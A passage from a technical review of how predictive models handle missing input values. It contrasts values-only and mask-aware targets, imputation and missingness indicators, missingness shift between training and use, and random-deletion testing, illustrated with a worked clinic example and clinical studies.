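Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model could aim for:

values-only: P(Y = y | X_obs = x_obs)

mask-aware: P(Y = y | X_obs = x_obs, M = m)

The values-only probability, which they call "missingness-unconditional", is the share of people with the outcome among everyone with the same observed input values, whether or not their other inputs are missing. The mask-aware probability, which they call "missingness-conditional", is the share among only those who also have the same inputs missing.

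In the clinic example, half of the high-risk patients have an abnormal result, so their values-only risk of disease is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. The same calculation gives 17% for everyone else. The mask-aware risk depends on the mechanism. Under (c), 45% of high-risk patients have a missing abnormal result and 7.5% have a missing normal result. Abnormal results therefore make up 86% of the group's missing results (45 / (45 + 7.5)), and the risk for a high-risk patient with no result is 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 10% = 70%.

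| Patient with no result | Values-only | Mask-aware, (a) and (b) | Mask-aware, (c) | Mask-aware, (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 45% | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 17% | 17% | 38% | 11% |

As long as the mechanism stays the same, the best mask-aware prediction is at least as accurate on average as the best values-only one, because it uses more information. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), so lower is better. In (c), for patients without a result, the Brier score is 0.277 for the values-only risks and 0.224 for the mask-aware risks.

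A mechanism that makes estimates unreliable can make prediction easier. In *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021) give an extreme example in which the outcome equals an input, a coin flip coded 0 or 1, and the input is missing exactly when the coin lands heads. A blank then means heads, so the prediction is always right. If half the values were instead missing completely at random, the best prediction for a blank would be one half, and the average squared error over all cases would be 1/8. They also give an example in which MNAR makes prediction harder, because the input is missing exactly when a second input that could otherwise replace it is uninformative.

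The same holds in the clinic. The best achievable Brier score over all patients is 0.123 under (a), 0.132 under (b) and (c), and 0.109 under (d), even though 30% of the results are missing under each. The best predictions are possible under (d), which is MNAR, and the MAR mechanism has the same score as the other MNAR mechanism.

### When the targets agree

The two targets agree if the outcome is independent of the mask given the observed values. MCAR is enough for this, and so is MAR if the mask does not depend on the outcome. Ferrini and colleagues prove a version of this result: under feature-MAR and label-MAR together, the mask carries no predictive information, so a method that models it has no theoretical advantage.

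The targets can also agree under MNAR. If the clinic's test results were unrelated to the disease, the disease risk among patients with missing results would be the same however often patients concealed abnormal ones.

MAR is not enough when the mask depends on the outcome. Suppose that early symptoms of the disease keep people at home, so that the result is missing for 60% of patients who develop the disease and 20% of those who do not, or about 30% overall. In the archive, which records who developed the disease, these data are MAR. But of every 100 high-risk patients, 38 have no result, and 27 of those 38 develop the disease, so the mask-aware risk for a high-risk patient with no result is 71%. For other patients with no result, it is 38%. These figures are nearly identical to those for clinic (c), where the data are MNAR.

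In this variant, whether a patient has a result is also informative. The risk is 67% instead of 80% after an abnormal result, and 5% instead of 10% after a normal one, because the people who come for the test are healthier. Under (c), the risks among patients with recorded results are still the correct 80% and 10%, because whether a result is missing depends only on the result itself. Catoire and colleagues treat agreement on complete cases as a separate, weaker condition, which is the one that matters for a model that will only receive complete inputs.

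Mask-aware probabilities are easier to learn than values-only ones. Every case in the archive comes with its mask, so under any mechanism the clinic can compare new patients with earlier ones who had the same inputs missing. The values-only risk after an abnormal result has to cover everyone with an abnormal result, including people the clinic can't identify because their result is missing. Learning that risk requires an assumption such as MAR, though Catoire and colleagues prove that a somewhat weaker one is enough. The mask may depend on the outcome, as in the example of early symptoms, if the analyst trains only on cases with a recorded outcome and the gaps in the outcome are themselves harmless.

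### Which method reaches which target

Imputation means filling in missing values with guesses, which can be anything from a constant to a model's output. Some methods impute missing values, and others use which values are missing as information.

| Method | Target | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the missing values | Values-only | MAR or the weaker condition above, and correct models |
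| Multiple imputation | Values-only | The same |
| One model per mask | Mask-aware | Enough cases with each mask |
| Constant imputation, then a flexible model | Mask-aware | A constant that marks the gap, used in both training and deployment |
| Imputation with missingness indicators | Mask-aware | A model that can combine the indicators with the other inputs |
| Trees that treat "missing" as a value | Mask-aware | Enough cases to learn from the gaps |

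Averaging over the missing values follows directly from the definition of the values-only target:

P(Y | x_obs) = Σ P(Y | x_obs, x_mis) × P(x_mis | x_obs), summed over x_mis.

The calculation that gave 45% needs one model for the outcome given all the inputs and another for the missing inputs given the observed ones. In (c), the clinic can learn the first model from complete records, but it can't learn the second reliably from the results on file. Only 10.5% of the recorded results in the high-risk group are abnormal, and using that figure in the formula gives a risk of 17%, far below both 45% and 70%.

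Multiple imputation approximates the sum by drawing several plausible values for each missing input, predicting with each and averaging the predictions. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) proved that this gives the best possible prediction if the mask depends only on inputs that are never missing. The proof assumes the analyst already has the best predictor for complete data and the right distribution to draw from.

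Filling in a missing input with a single plausible value may not give the best prediction, even under MCAR. In an example from Josse and colleagues, the input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is its square plus noise. When the input is missing, the best prediction is the average square, 1/3. Filling in the average input, 1/2, and squaring it gives 1/4.

Statisticians recommend using the outcome to help fill gaps in the training data, but a new patient's outcome is unknown. The clinic therefore needs an imputation model that works without the outcome and for one patient at a time. Josse and colleagues point out that many programs accept only a whole data set and return a completed one, without a model that could be applied to new cases.

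### Using the gap as information

The most direct way to reach the mask-aware target is to train a separate model for each mask. This works under any mechanism, but ten inputs allow 1,024 masks and thirty allow more than a billion, so there will be few or no training cases for many of them. A common variant trains each model on every case that has at least the inputs it needs. This gives each model more data, but it mixes cases with different masks, and Catoire and colleagues show that in general it reaches neither target.

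Constant imputation puts the same number in every gap. Statisticians dislike it because it distorts the distribution of the input, but a flexible model can learn to treat the number as a code for "missing". Bertsimas and colleagues work out when this succeeds. Let α be the share of filled-in cases among all those that have the constant after imputation, for given values of the other inputs. With unlimited data, the model's prediction at the constant is

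α × (average outcome of cases with the value missing) + (1 − α) × (average outcome of cases that really have that value).

For a patient with a missing value, this is right in general only if α = 1, meaning that the constant never occurs as a real value. That condition practically always holds for a continuous input, since almost nobody has a blood pressure exactly equal to the average. It fails for a categorical input if the constant is the most common category.

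Suppose that clinic (c) records every missing result as "normal". In the high-risk group, 52.5% of patients then have a filled-in "normal" and 42.5% a real one, so the filled-in share of "normal" records is α = 0.55. The model predicts 0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 10% = 43% for every patient recorded as "normal", although the risk is 10% for those who tested normal and 70% for those with no result. Recording "missing" as a third category avoids the error. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that imputed values should be as conspicuous as possible for prediction, the opposite of what estimation requires.

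The researchers compared the two treatments on 41 data sets with gaps in categorical inputs. When they generated the outcomes themselves, filling in the most common category reduced accuracy by about 0.03 to 0.06 on average. On the 35 data sets with real outcomes, they found no significant difference. They suggest that limited data and limited models may matter more in practice than the error in the formula.

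Missingness indicators are extra inputs that record which of the original inputs are missing. Josse and colleagues give an example where they are necessary. A coin toss decides whether an input is missing, and the outcome equals the input if it is present and three times the input if it is missing. Even someone who learned the missing value would predict badly without knowing that it had been missing.

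Adding missingness indicators can improve predictions even under MCAR. In *Imputation for Prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) found this improvement after deleting 20% or 50% of the values completely at random from 19 data sets, although they cite a proof that the best linear predictor gives the indicators zero weight under MCAR. The indicators are uninformative about the outcome in this case, but they probably help because they show which numbers in a completed row are measurements and which are guesses, so a model can rely less on the guesses.

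Decision trees can handle missing inputs without imputation. A tree repeatedly splits the cases in two, for instance into those with a blood pressure above and below 140. In the method called "missing incorporated in attribute", training tries each split with the cases missing the value on the left and then on the right. It also tries separating those cases from all the others, and keeps the option with the lowest error. In clinic (c), a tree could first separate patients without a result and then split them by risk group, which would give the correct 70% and 38%. Widely used software such as XGBoost includes this method.

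Surrogate splits, an older alternative, send a case with a missing value left or right according to another input that usually gives the same division. In a simple example with MCAR values, Josse and colleagues show that surrogates do better if the other input closely tracks the missing one and worse if it does not.

### Why almost any imputation works in the limit

Constant imputation is one case of a more general result. In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) studied the common two-step procedure of filling in missing values by a fixed rule and then training a model on the completed data. They proved that for almost every smooth rule, a sufficiently flexible learner reaches the best possible mask-aware prediction as the data grow without limit. This holds under MCAR, MAR and MNAR, and for any number of missing inputs.

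With two continuous inputs, each case can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and complete cases are scattered over the sheet. If the second input is missing, the rule computes it from the first, so all such cases lie on a curve. Cases without the first input lie on another curve, and cases with neither all land on a single point. A complete case has zero probability of falling on either curve, and the curves normally cross only at isolated points, so one can almost always tell from a completed case's position which inputs were missing. A single function can therefore give the best prediction for complete cases everywhere off the curves, and on each curve the best prediction for that curve's mask. A flexible enough learner approaches this function. The same argument holds with more inputs, where the curves become surfaces of various dimensions.

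"Almost every" excludes rules that place incomplete cases with two different masks on the same curve. For example, if a rule fills in a missing second input as twice the first, and a missing first input as half the second, both kinds of incomplete case lie on one line and no learner can distinguish them. The slightest change to either formula separates the lines. The theorem also requires continuous inputs, which is why recording missing results as "normal" can fail in the clinic. It also assumes that the noise in the outcome averages zero given the observed inputs and the mask, which rules out outcomes that depend directly on the mask, although the construction would work for them too.

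The function the learner has to approximate is usually difficult to learn, because it may have to jump as soon as a point leaves a curve of filled-in points, and functions with jumps generally take more data to learn. Better imputation does not remove the jumps. Le Morvan and colleagues consider filling each gap with its exact expected value given everything observed, including which values are missing. They prove that no continuous function can then be optimal unless the best predictor for complete data is also the best predictor for the filled-in data. This is because, if complete cases of every kind occur, a continuous function that is right for all of them must equal the complete-data predictor everywhere, including on the curves, where that predictor is wrong for filled-in cases.

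For instance, let the outcome be the sum of the squares of two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5. If the first input is 0 and the second is missing, the expected value of the second is 0, and plugging it in gives a prediction of 0. The correct prediction is 0.75, the expected square of the missing input. This is above 0 because the input could be well above or below 0, and its square is positive either way.

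The practical effect varies. Le Morvan and colleagues generated data with 50 inputs, deleted half the entries and trained on 100,000 cases. A neural network given the exact expected values came close to the best possible score in every setting, even though such networks can only represent continuous functions. With ordinary imputation and self-masking, however, adding missingness indicators markedly improved the network's predictions. In the limit covered by the theorem, the indicators would be unnecessary because the completed data already show which entries were missing. So 100,000 cases were too few for these networks to reach that limit.

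The theorem's guarantee does not extend to rigid models, such as a straight line. Bertsimas and colleagues consider an outcome proportional to a single input whose highest values are always missing. If the input is standard normal and the top 30% is missing, the missing values average 1.16 and the recorded ones −0.50. Mean imputation fills every gap with −0.50, so a straight line fitted to the completed data cannot be right for both the recorded and the missing cases. In their experiment, replacing the line with a choice of line, tree or random forest improved the predictions but needed far more data. Learning the filled-in value together with the line solved the problem with few cases. Adding an indicator for missingness would also work here, since it lets the line shift up for the missing cases.

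The theorem also does not cover a change in the missingness mechanism. If clinic (c) began to lose results only by accident, a model trained there before the change would still give a high-risk patient with a missing result a 70% risk, but the correct figure would be 45%.

### A simulation with five mechanisms

Catoire and colleagues tested the distinction between the targets on simulated data with two inputs and a continuous outcome, where only the first input could be missing. They compared five scenarios that had the same relation between inputs and outcome and differed only in the missingness mechanism. The gaps were MCAR in scenario 1, and in scenario 2 they were MAR and did not depend on the outcome. They depended on the missing input in scenario 3, on both the missing input and the outcome in scenario 4, and on the outcome but not the missing input in scenario 5. (They label scenario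 5 MNAR because they also allow for missing outcomes, but every outcome was recorded in the main simulation, so it fits the definition of MAR used here.) For each scenario they raised the missing rate from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, each time training linear models on 1,000 cases and testing them on another 1,000.

The best values-only and mask-aware predictions were the same in scenarios 1 and 2. In the other three scenarios, the best mask-aware prediction had the lower error. Training one model per mask came close to the mask-aware optimum in all five scenarios, as did multiple imputation and averaging when they included missingness indicators. Without indicators, both methods came close to the values-only optimum in scenario 5 but were not close to either optimum in scenarios 3 and 4.

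A breakdown by mask shows that in scenarios 3 and 4, multiple imputation without indicators made its errors on the complete cases. For cases with the input missing, it was close to the values-only optimum in every scenario.

For example, suppose that clinic (c) imputes results using risk group and disease. The clinic knows who developed the disease, so the completed data have the right overall risk in each group, and a high-risk patient with no result correctly gets the values-only risk of 45%. But the imputation creates too few abnormal results. In the completed data for the high-risk group, 94% of patients with an abnormal result and 30% of those with a normal one have the disease, whereas the true figures are 80% and 10%. A model trained on the completed data would make these errors for patients whose results are on file.

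The simulation used the same mechanism for training and testing, and the models suited the data. It therefore confirms the theory under favourable conditions but shows little about how the methods compare when data are scarce or the models are wrong.

### Injured patients in Bordeaux

Catoire and colleagues also applied three of the methods to real data on 678 adults admitted to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-velocity accidents between 2017 and 2019. They used the methods to predict severe trauma from age, altered mental status, coagulation disorders and hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen). Of the 678 patients, 147 (21.7%) had severe trauma. Age was always recorded, but 254 patients were missing at least one of the other inputs.

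Of the 121 patients with no record of whether they had hypoxaemia, 48 (40%) had severe trauma, compared with 18% of those recorded as having hypoxaemia and 18% of those recorded as not having it. A missing value was therefore a sign of higher risk, while the recorded value on its own did not help predict severe trauma. Catoire and colleagues had suggested that staff might skip the oxygen measurement when a patient looked stable, which would have made a missing value a sign of lower risk.

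The comparison of methods is harder to interpret. Catoire and colleagues predicted each patient's outcome with logistic regressions trained on all the other patients. The Brier score was 0.165 for one model per mask, 0.228 for multiple imputation, and 0.299 for multiple imputation with indicators. They take the first score as a sign that the mask carried predictive information, but giving every patient the same 21.7% risk would score 0.170, which is within the 95% confidence interval for one model per mask (0.147 to 0.183) and much better than either kind of multiple imputation. Something other than the choice of target must have harmed the two imputation methods. Catoire and colleagues attribute the poor result with indicators to a model that could not combine the indicators with the other inputs, but that does not explain why imputation without indicators also did worse than the constant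 prediction.

The advantage of using one model per mask came mostly from the 424 complete cases, where this approach scored 0.129 against 0.229 for multiple imputation. It did worse on most of the rarer masks, as expected for models trained on a few dozen patients or fewer.

### Health databases with natural gaps

*Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) is a larger early study that compares 12 ways of handling missing values on 13 prediction tasks. It uses the gaps already present in four databases: French trauma records, the UK Biobank, American intensive-care records and an American health survey. All 12 were tested with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Training sets ranged from 2,500 to 100,000 cases.

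Among methods that trained only one such model, trees that treat "missing" as a value had the best average rank, 4.3 out of 12, followed by mean imputation with indicators at 5.2. A more elaborate method, which predicts each input from the others, ranked 6.0 with indicators. Without indicators it ranked 9.0, behind mean imputation without indicators at 7.5. Training 100 models on resampled data and combining their predictions gave the best ranks overall, 2.6 and 2.8, but took about a hundred times as much computing. This gain seems to come from combining models rather than from better imputation, since it was just as large with mean imputation and indicators.

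Many of these differences are uncertain. With 12 methods and only 13 tasks, a test that compared all the methods at once found almost no significant differences between the trees and the others. Pairwise tests on the smallest training sets favoured the trees over every other single-model method, but only three of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only four tasks had enough data for the largest training sets.

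Because indicators helped, Perez-Lebel and colleagues infer that the gaps were informative, meaning that either the inputs were MNAR or the outcome was related to the mask. This is plausible for hospital data, but the ranks alone do not establish it, because Le Morvan and Varoquaux later found that indicators helped under MCAR too.

The researchers also found that inputs with over 80% of their values missing mattered about as much to the predictions as the others. They measured this by shuffling one input at a time among the patients and recording the drop in the score. Shuffling a column moves its blanks along with its values, so some of the measured importance may come from the blanks. Perez-Lebel and colleagues warn that predictions based on missingness may be fragile. For example, a hospital may weigh patients at a scheduled admission but not in the emergency department. A model that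 treats a missing weight as a sign of an emergency depends on the hospital keeping that routine.

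## What happens when missingness changes between training and use?

If the hospital that weighs patients only at scheduled admissions began weighing emergency patients too, a missing weight would no longer suggest an emergency. Missingness shift is this kind of change in the missingness mechanism between training, testing and use. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines it strictly, as a change only in the probability of the mask given the inputs and outcome, while the joint distribution of inputs and outcome stays the same.

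### Ordinary causes

Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the records of a regional healthcare provider. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a record of vaccination, although national data put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many of the others had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise quickly without any change in the patients' health.

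Changes in prices and guidelines can also change what a missing value means. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MRI scans, which doctors now order more often, so a missing scan no longer means what it did. New equipment can have the same effect. A factory gauge might return a blank above 50 degrees. If the factory replaces it with one that has a wider range, a blank no longer means "hot" and may mean only that the power failed. Moving a model to another site can remove whole inputs. *SHIFT* (2026) describes this problem for genomic models, which arises because hospitals use sequencing panels that cover different genes. Catoire and colleagues add that researchers sometimes cause the shift by filling gaps in the training data with measurements that won't be available when the model is used.

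Using the model can also change the missingness mechanism. According to *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020), this depends partly on how doctors receive the predictions. If software flags high-risk patients in the background, doctors may not know which inputs it uses and may keep ordering tests as before. A printed score chart that lists cholesterol shows them what to measure, so fewer cholesterol values are likely to be missing. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) raises the related worry that doctors may change their minds about ordering a test because they know that ordering it affects the prediction, which would create a feedback loop.

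### The trade-off in using the mask

Suppose the clinic trains a mask-aware model under (c), where most abnormal results are missing. For patients with no result, the model predicts a 70% risk in the high-risk group and 38% for everyone else. Then the clinic starts sending nurses to patients who stay away, and results go missing only when the analyser breaks down, as in (a). The correct risks for patients with no result are now 45% and 17%. If doctors instead start skipping the test for patients who look well, as in (d), the correct risks are 20% and 11%. In both cases the model still predicts 70% and 38%, because a missing result is recorded the same way.

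The table covers only patients without a result. The values-only risks are 45% and 17% throughout.

| Mechanism in use | Average risk predicted by the model from (c) | Share who develop the disease | Brier score, model from (c) | Brier score, values-only risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c), no change | 52% | 52% | 0.224 | 0.277 |
| (a) | 46% | 24% | 0.216 | 0.168 |
| (d) | 44% | 13% | 0.213 | 0.124 |

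After the change to (a), the model predicts almost twice as many cases of disease as occur, and after the change to (d) more than three times as many. Its Brier score still improves slightly, because the outcomes of the patients who now lack a result are easier to predict. A clinic that monitored only this score would miss the overprediction, but would see it if it compared the average prediction with the share of patients who fall ill.

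Which model is better depends on how likely a change is. If the only alternative to (c) is (a), the mask-aware model has the lower expected Brier score as long as (c) is at least 48% likely to continue. If the alternative is (d), the threshold is about 63%. Catoire and colleagues describe the same trade-off between the information in the mask and the risk of distortion, and note that the shift does not affect a model that correctly predicts the values-only risk. In this example, 45% remains the correct risk among all high-risk patients, but under (d) it is still far too high for those who have no result.

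In this clinic, the values-only risks for patients without a result are easy to learn. Risk group and disease are on file for everyone, so a model trained on all patients without using the test result gives 45% and 17%. The risks for patients with a result are harder to learn because they also depend on people whose results are missing. An analyst who imputed the missing results under (c) as if they were MAR would get these risks wrong, so leaving the mask out of a model does not guarantee correct values-only predictions.

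### Changes that leave the best prediction alone

Covariate shift is a change in how common different inputs are, while the probability of the outcome for any given inputs stays the same. An example is a clinic that begins to see older patients whose risk at each age is the same as before. Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if the model receives the mask along with the values, and the mask depends either on nothing or only on inputs that are never missing. If x_c denotes those complete inputs, then

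P(y | x_obs, m) = P(m | x_c) P(x_obs, y) / [P(m | x_c) P(x_obs)] = P(y | x_obs).

Only the factor P(m | x_c) differs between training and use, and it cancels, much as the mechanism did in Rubin's derivation.

A model that has learned the right answer for every mask then needs no adjustment. A model too simple to do so may need adjusting, because it fits best where training cases are most common. The usual remedy is to give more weight to training cases whose inputs will be more common in use than in training. Reweighting cannot help with masks that never occurred in training.

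Rockenschaub and colleagues extend the result to any pair of mechanisms in which the mask depends only on observed inputs, and show that it does not hold in general if either mechanism breaks this condition. The best predictions therefore stay at 45% and 17% when the mechanism changes from (a) to (b), but not when it changes from (c) to (a).

The condition also fails when missingness depends on the outcome, and this can affect risk estimates even for patients with complete data. In the earlier variant of the clinic, where early symptoms kept people at home, the risk after a recorded abnormal result was 67%. If results later went missing only by accident, the correct figure would be 80%. Rockenschaub and colleagues also describe a shift that analysts create when they use the outcome to impute the training data. The filled-in values then contain information that is unavailable for new patients,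 so training and use differ even when the missingness mechanism has not changed.

The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, and real models are less stable. Rockenschaub and colleagues simulated 50 inputs, trained models on 100,000 cases with half the entries missing, and tested them with a quarter missing. As expected, the best predictor stayed the same under MCAR and MAR. Under self-masking, keeping the old best predictor increased the error only slightly, and hardly at all when the inputs were strongly correlated, so an MNAR shift need not be severe. The trained models lost more accuracy. A network given both regression-imputed inputs and the mask did particularly badly under self-masking with weakly correlated inputs. When half the entries were missing at testing, some methods did better if trained with a quarter missing than with half missing, perhaps because training on fuller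 data improved their imputation.

Even MCAR gaps can mislead a system that chooses which tests to order. In *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data*, Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026) study records that lack many tests that would be available for any new patient. In their example, a first test has no diagnostic value by itself but shows which of two follow-up tests will settle the diagnosis. The two steps cost as much as a single shortcut test that is right 75% of the time.

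Suppose each follow-up test is missing from the training records with probability p. A system trained without the mask estimates that starting with the first test leads to a correct diagnosis with probability (1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2, because its diagnosis is right only half the time when the follow-up is missing. If p is above one half, the system chooses the shortcut, even though the two-step plan would always be right for new patients. No amount of additional data corrects this as long as the system ignores the mask.

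### Missing values recorded as zeros

The problem reduces to covariate shift only if the model can distinguish missing values from recorded ones. It cannot do so with the vaccination records, because "no record of vaccination" covers both unvaccinated people and people whose vaccination the hospital never heard about. Zhou and colleagues devote most of their analysis to this case. They assume that each input turns into a zero with a fixed probability, independently of its value, the other inputs and the outcome. This mechanism is MCAR, but the model has no mask showing which zeros are missing values.

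A change in the missing rates alone can then make a linear model predict badly. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two identical inputs. If the first is almost always missing in training, the best linear predictor puts nearly all its weight on the second. If the second is almost always missing in use, the model predicts close to zero for nearly everyone and does no better than predicting the average outcome.

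Their second example is worse. With particular numbers, let X1 be a standard normal input, and let

X2 = −3 X1 + e2 and Y = 3 X1 + X2 + eY,

where e2 and eY are independent standard normal noise. The best predictor from complete data is 3 X1 + X2, with an average squared error of 1. The two terms 3 X1 and −3 X1 cancel, so Y equals e2 + eY and has a variance of only 2. If X1 turns into a zero, the predictor is left with X2 alone, and nothing cancels the −3 X1 inside it. The error for such a case is 3² + 1 = 10, five times the error from always predicting the mean.

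| Average squared error | X1 complete | X1 zero for half the cases | X1 always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on complete data | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Always predicting the mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best linear predictor for the new rate | 1 | 1.82 | 1.9 |
| Best predictor if the mask is available | 1 | 1.45 | 1.9 |

If we replace both 3s with a larger number b, the ratio between the first two errors in the last column becomes (b² + 1)/2, which grows without limit as b increases. This is what Zhou and colleagues mean when they say that the best linear predictor from training can be arbitrarily worse than the mean, even though both mechanisms are completely at random.

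### Correcting for a change in rates

Nobody can recover the missing rates themselves from such data. If 25% of patients have a vaccination record, perhaps 25% had the vaccine and the hospital recorded them all, or perhaps 50% had it and the hospital missed half. But the correction needs only the change in the rates. A nonzero entry is always genuine, so the ratio

k_j = share of nonzero entries for input j in use / share in training

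equals the probability of recording the input in use divided by the same probability in training. The true share of nonzero values cancels.

The weights of a linear regression depend on two sets of averages. The matrix A contains the average products of pairs of inputs, and the vector v contains the average product of each input with the outcome. Before any outcomes are known, an analyst can compute A from the new inputs but cannot compute v. Zhou and colleagues show that multiplying each entry of v from the training data by its k_j gives the right vector for the new setting, so that

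β_use = A_use⁻¹ (k ⊙ v_train),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (The formula in their main text has 1 − k in place of k, but the derivation in their appendix gives k.) In the numerical case with half of X1 missing, k is (0.5, 1) and v_train is (0, 1). The formula changes the weights from (3, 1) to about (0.55, 0.18), which brings the error down from 5.5 to 1.82.

A second correction works for any kind of model, provided every k_j is at most 1. The analyst deletes training entries at random with probability 1 − k_j and trains on what remains, which has the same distribution as the data in use. But if a new intake form raised recorded vaccinations from 40.5% to 81%, k would be 2, and deleting entries could not restore the missing records, though the linear formula would still apply.

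Both corrections require that the patients stay the same, that values go missing independently of everything else, and that each input has some chance of being recorded in training. The linear formula worked very well in simulations that met these conditions. With duplicate inputs, it cut the linear model's error from 1.26 to 0.19 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.18 for a linear model trained on labelled data from the new setting. Unadjusted boosted trees did as well as trees trained in the new setting in that simulation, but in a second one their error was more than twice as large (0.475 against 0.200).

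The extreme example is a worst case, and the damage was much milder on three public data sets with real inputs and artificial linear outcomes. When missing rates could go up or down, adjustment reduced the linear model's error from 0.380 to 0.363, from 0.480 to 0.442 and from 0.320 to 0.291.

The correction failed on real intensive-care data. Zhou and colleagues used a linear model trained in one hospital to predict death within 48 hours in another. The correction raised the average squared error from 0.143 to 0.439 in one direction and from 0.122 to 0.373 in the other, while predicting the average death rate for every patient would have given an error of about 0.09. They point out that the two hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as their records, and that doctors order tests according to a patient's condition. The method suits a sudden clerical change within one institution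 better than a move between institutions.

### Evidence from changed clinical recording

In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) looked for a natural change in recording within a single hospital. They used the first 24 hours of laboratory tests from 31,692 intensive-care patients to predict later survival. Among patients who went on to do well, staff ordered fewer kinds of test for those admitted at weekends than for similar patients admitted on weekdays. They trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, with equal sample sizes, and tested both on the same weekend patients. Each version was scored by its C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients whose risks the model ranks in the right order. The difference between the two scores is the "transfer loss".

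DeepJoint, the model developed by Jeanselme and colleagues, predicts survival, when the next tests will take place and which ones staff will order. This is meant to make its internal summary of the patient depend less on one recording routine. Its overall transfer loss was 0.011, the same as for a network that received the masks and the times between tests only as inputs. A similar network that ignored the recording process had a loss of 0.016. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the process harms transfer, contrary to common advice.

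The evidence for this is weak, because the standard deviations were about 0.01, larger than most of the differences between models, and the largest loss (0.020) belonged to another network that received the masks. Weekend patients also have worse outcomes, so the recording process may not be the only thing that changed. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that hiding the mask makes a model safer. This may be because the networks without masks received data with the gaps filled by earlier results or averages. As the theory of imputation predicts, a flexible network can often recognise such values and so learn from the mask anyway.

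An overall result can hide the effect of different recording habits. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi, 2026) studies a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the true one 90% of the time. The sets included the true answer for 90% of all patients in a multi-hospital data set, but for only 82% of a subgroup with few missing values. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues found in simulations and surgical data that common combinations of methods for handling gaps give biased estimates of how a model will perform in use. They recommend using the same imputation method for training and validation if doctors will use the model on incomplete data, and multiple imputation at both stages if the model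 will require complete data.

Some models are designed to withstand unforeseen changes in the mask. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes one called StableMiss, based on the idea that each mask has a best predictor that stays the same when masks become more or less common. The model learns these predictors jointly, and a further step reduces its reliance on correlations between the inputs and the mask. After training with 50% of values missing, StableMiss was 31% to 44% closer to the best possible error than the next best method when the masks changed. The idea of a stable predictor for each mask holds when missingness changes from (a) to (b). When it changes from (c) to (a), the best prediction for the same blank also changes, so the model has no stable predictor to learn.

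## What does deleting inputs at random actually test?

The usual way to test how a model copes with missing inputs is to delete inputs at random. This correctly predicts the effect of gaps that arise by chance. The effect of other gaps depends on whether inputs go missing more often in the cases where losing them does the most harm, which the test does not measure.

### The usual procedure

The developer starts with data that have no gaps and trains a model, then deletes each entry of the test set with the same probability, independently of everything else, and records the score. Repeating this at several deletion rates gives a curve of score against missing rate.

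*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) calls deleting entries from complete data sets a common and rigorous way to compare imputation methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of uncertainty in imputation, explains that this approach is appealing because the experimenter knows the true value of every deleted entry and controls which inputs lose values, under what conditions and how often. For similar reasons, *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) uses only complete data sets, 98 of them in its main evaluation.

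*Data Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure to test Schema-1, a model for tables. It keeps the training data complete and deletes test values under MCAR at six rates from 0 to 70%. The score is the AUC, roughly the probability that a model ranks a case with the outcome above a case without it. Averaged over 15 data sets, the AUC of XGBoost with mean imputation falls from 0.924 with no gaps to 0.642 with 70% of values missing. Schema-1 scores higher with 70% missing than any other system tested with 50% missing. The paper cites medical records that "skip tests" as a reason for the experiment, but doctors rarely skip tests at random. It examines MAR and MNAR gaps only in a separate comparison of imputation methods.

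*TIME* (2025) presents a model that combines a table with images. The paper tests it by deleting 10% to 50% of the table entries in one data set, and concludes from the gentle decline in accuracy that the model "is robust to missing values". The images stayed intact, and accuracy declined less in the version that relied more on them, so the gentle decline partly reflects how little the model relied on the table. Ferrini and colleagues report that most earlier tests of models for network-structured data also considered only MCAR gaps.

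### Where the test and reality differ

Let ℓ_m(x, y) be a trained model's loss on a case with inputs x and outcome y when the mask is m. The loss could be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared error of a prediction. Let π_m(x, y) = P(M = m | X = x, Y = y) be the probability of that mask under the real mechanism. The expected loss in use is

L_use = E[ Σ π_m(X, Y) ℓ_m(X, Y) ], summed over the masks m.

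Now let p_m = E[π_m(X, Y)], the overall share of cases with mask m. Suppose a random-deletion test uses the same population and produces each mask equally often, but assigns the masks to cases by lottery. Every case then has probability p_m of receiving mask m, so the expected loss in the test is

L_test = Σ p_m E[ℓ_m(X, Y)].

Subtracting one from the other gives

L_use − L_test = Σ ( E[π_m ℓ_m] − E[π_m] E[ℓ_m] ) = Σ Cov(π_m, ℓ_m).

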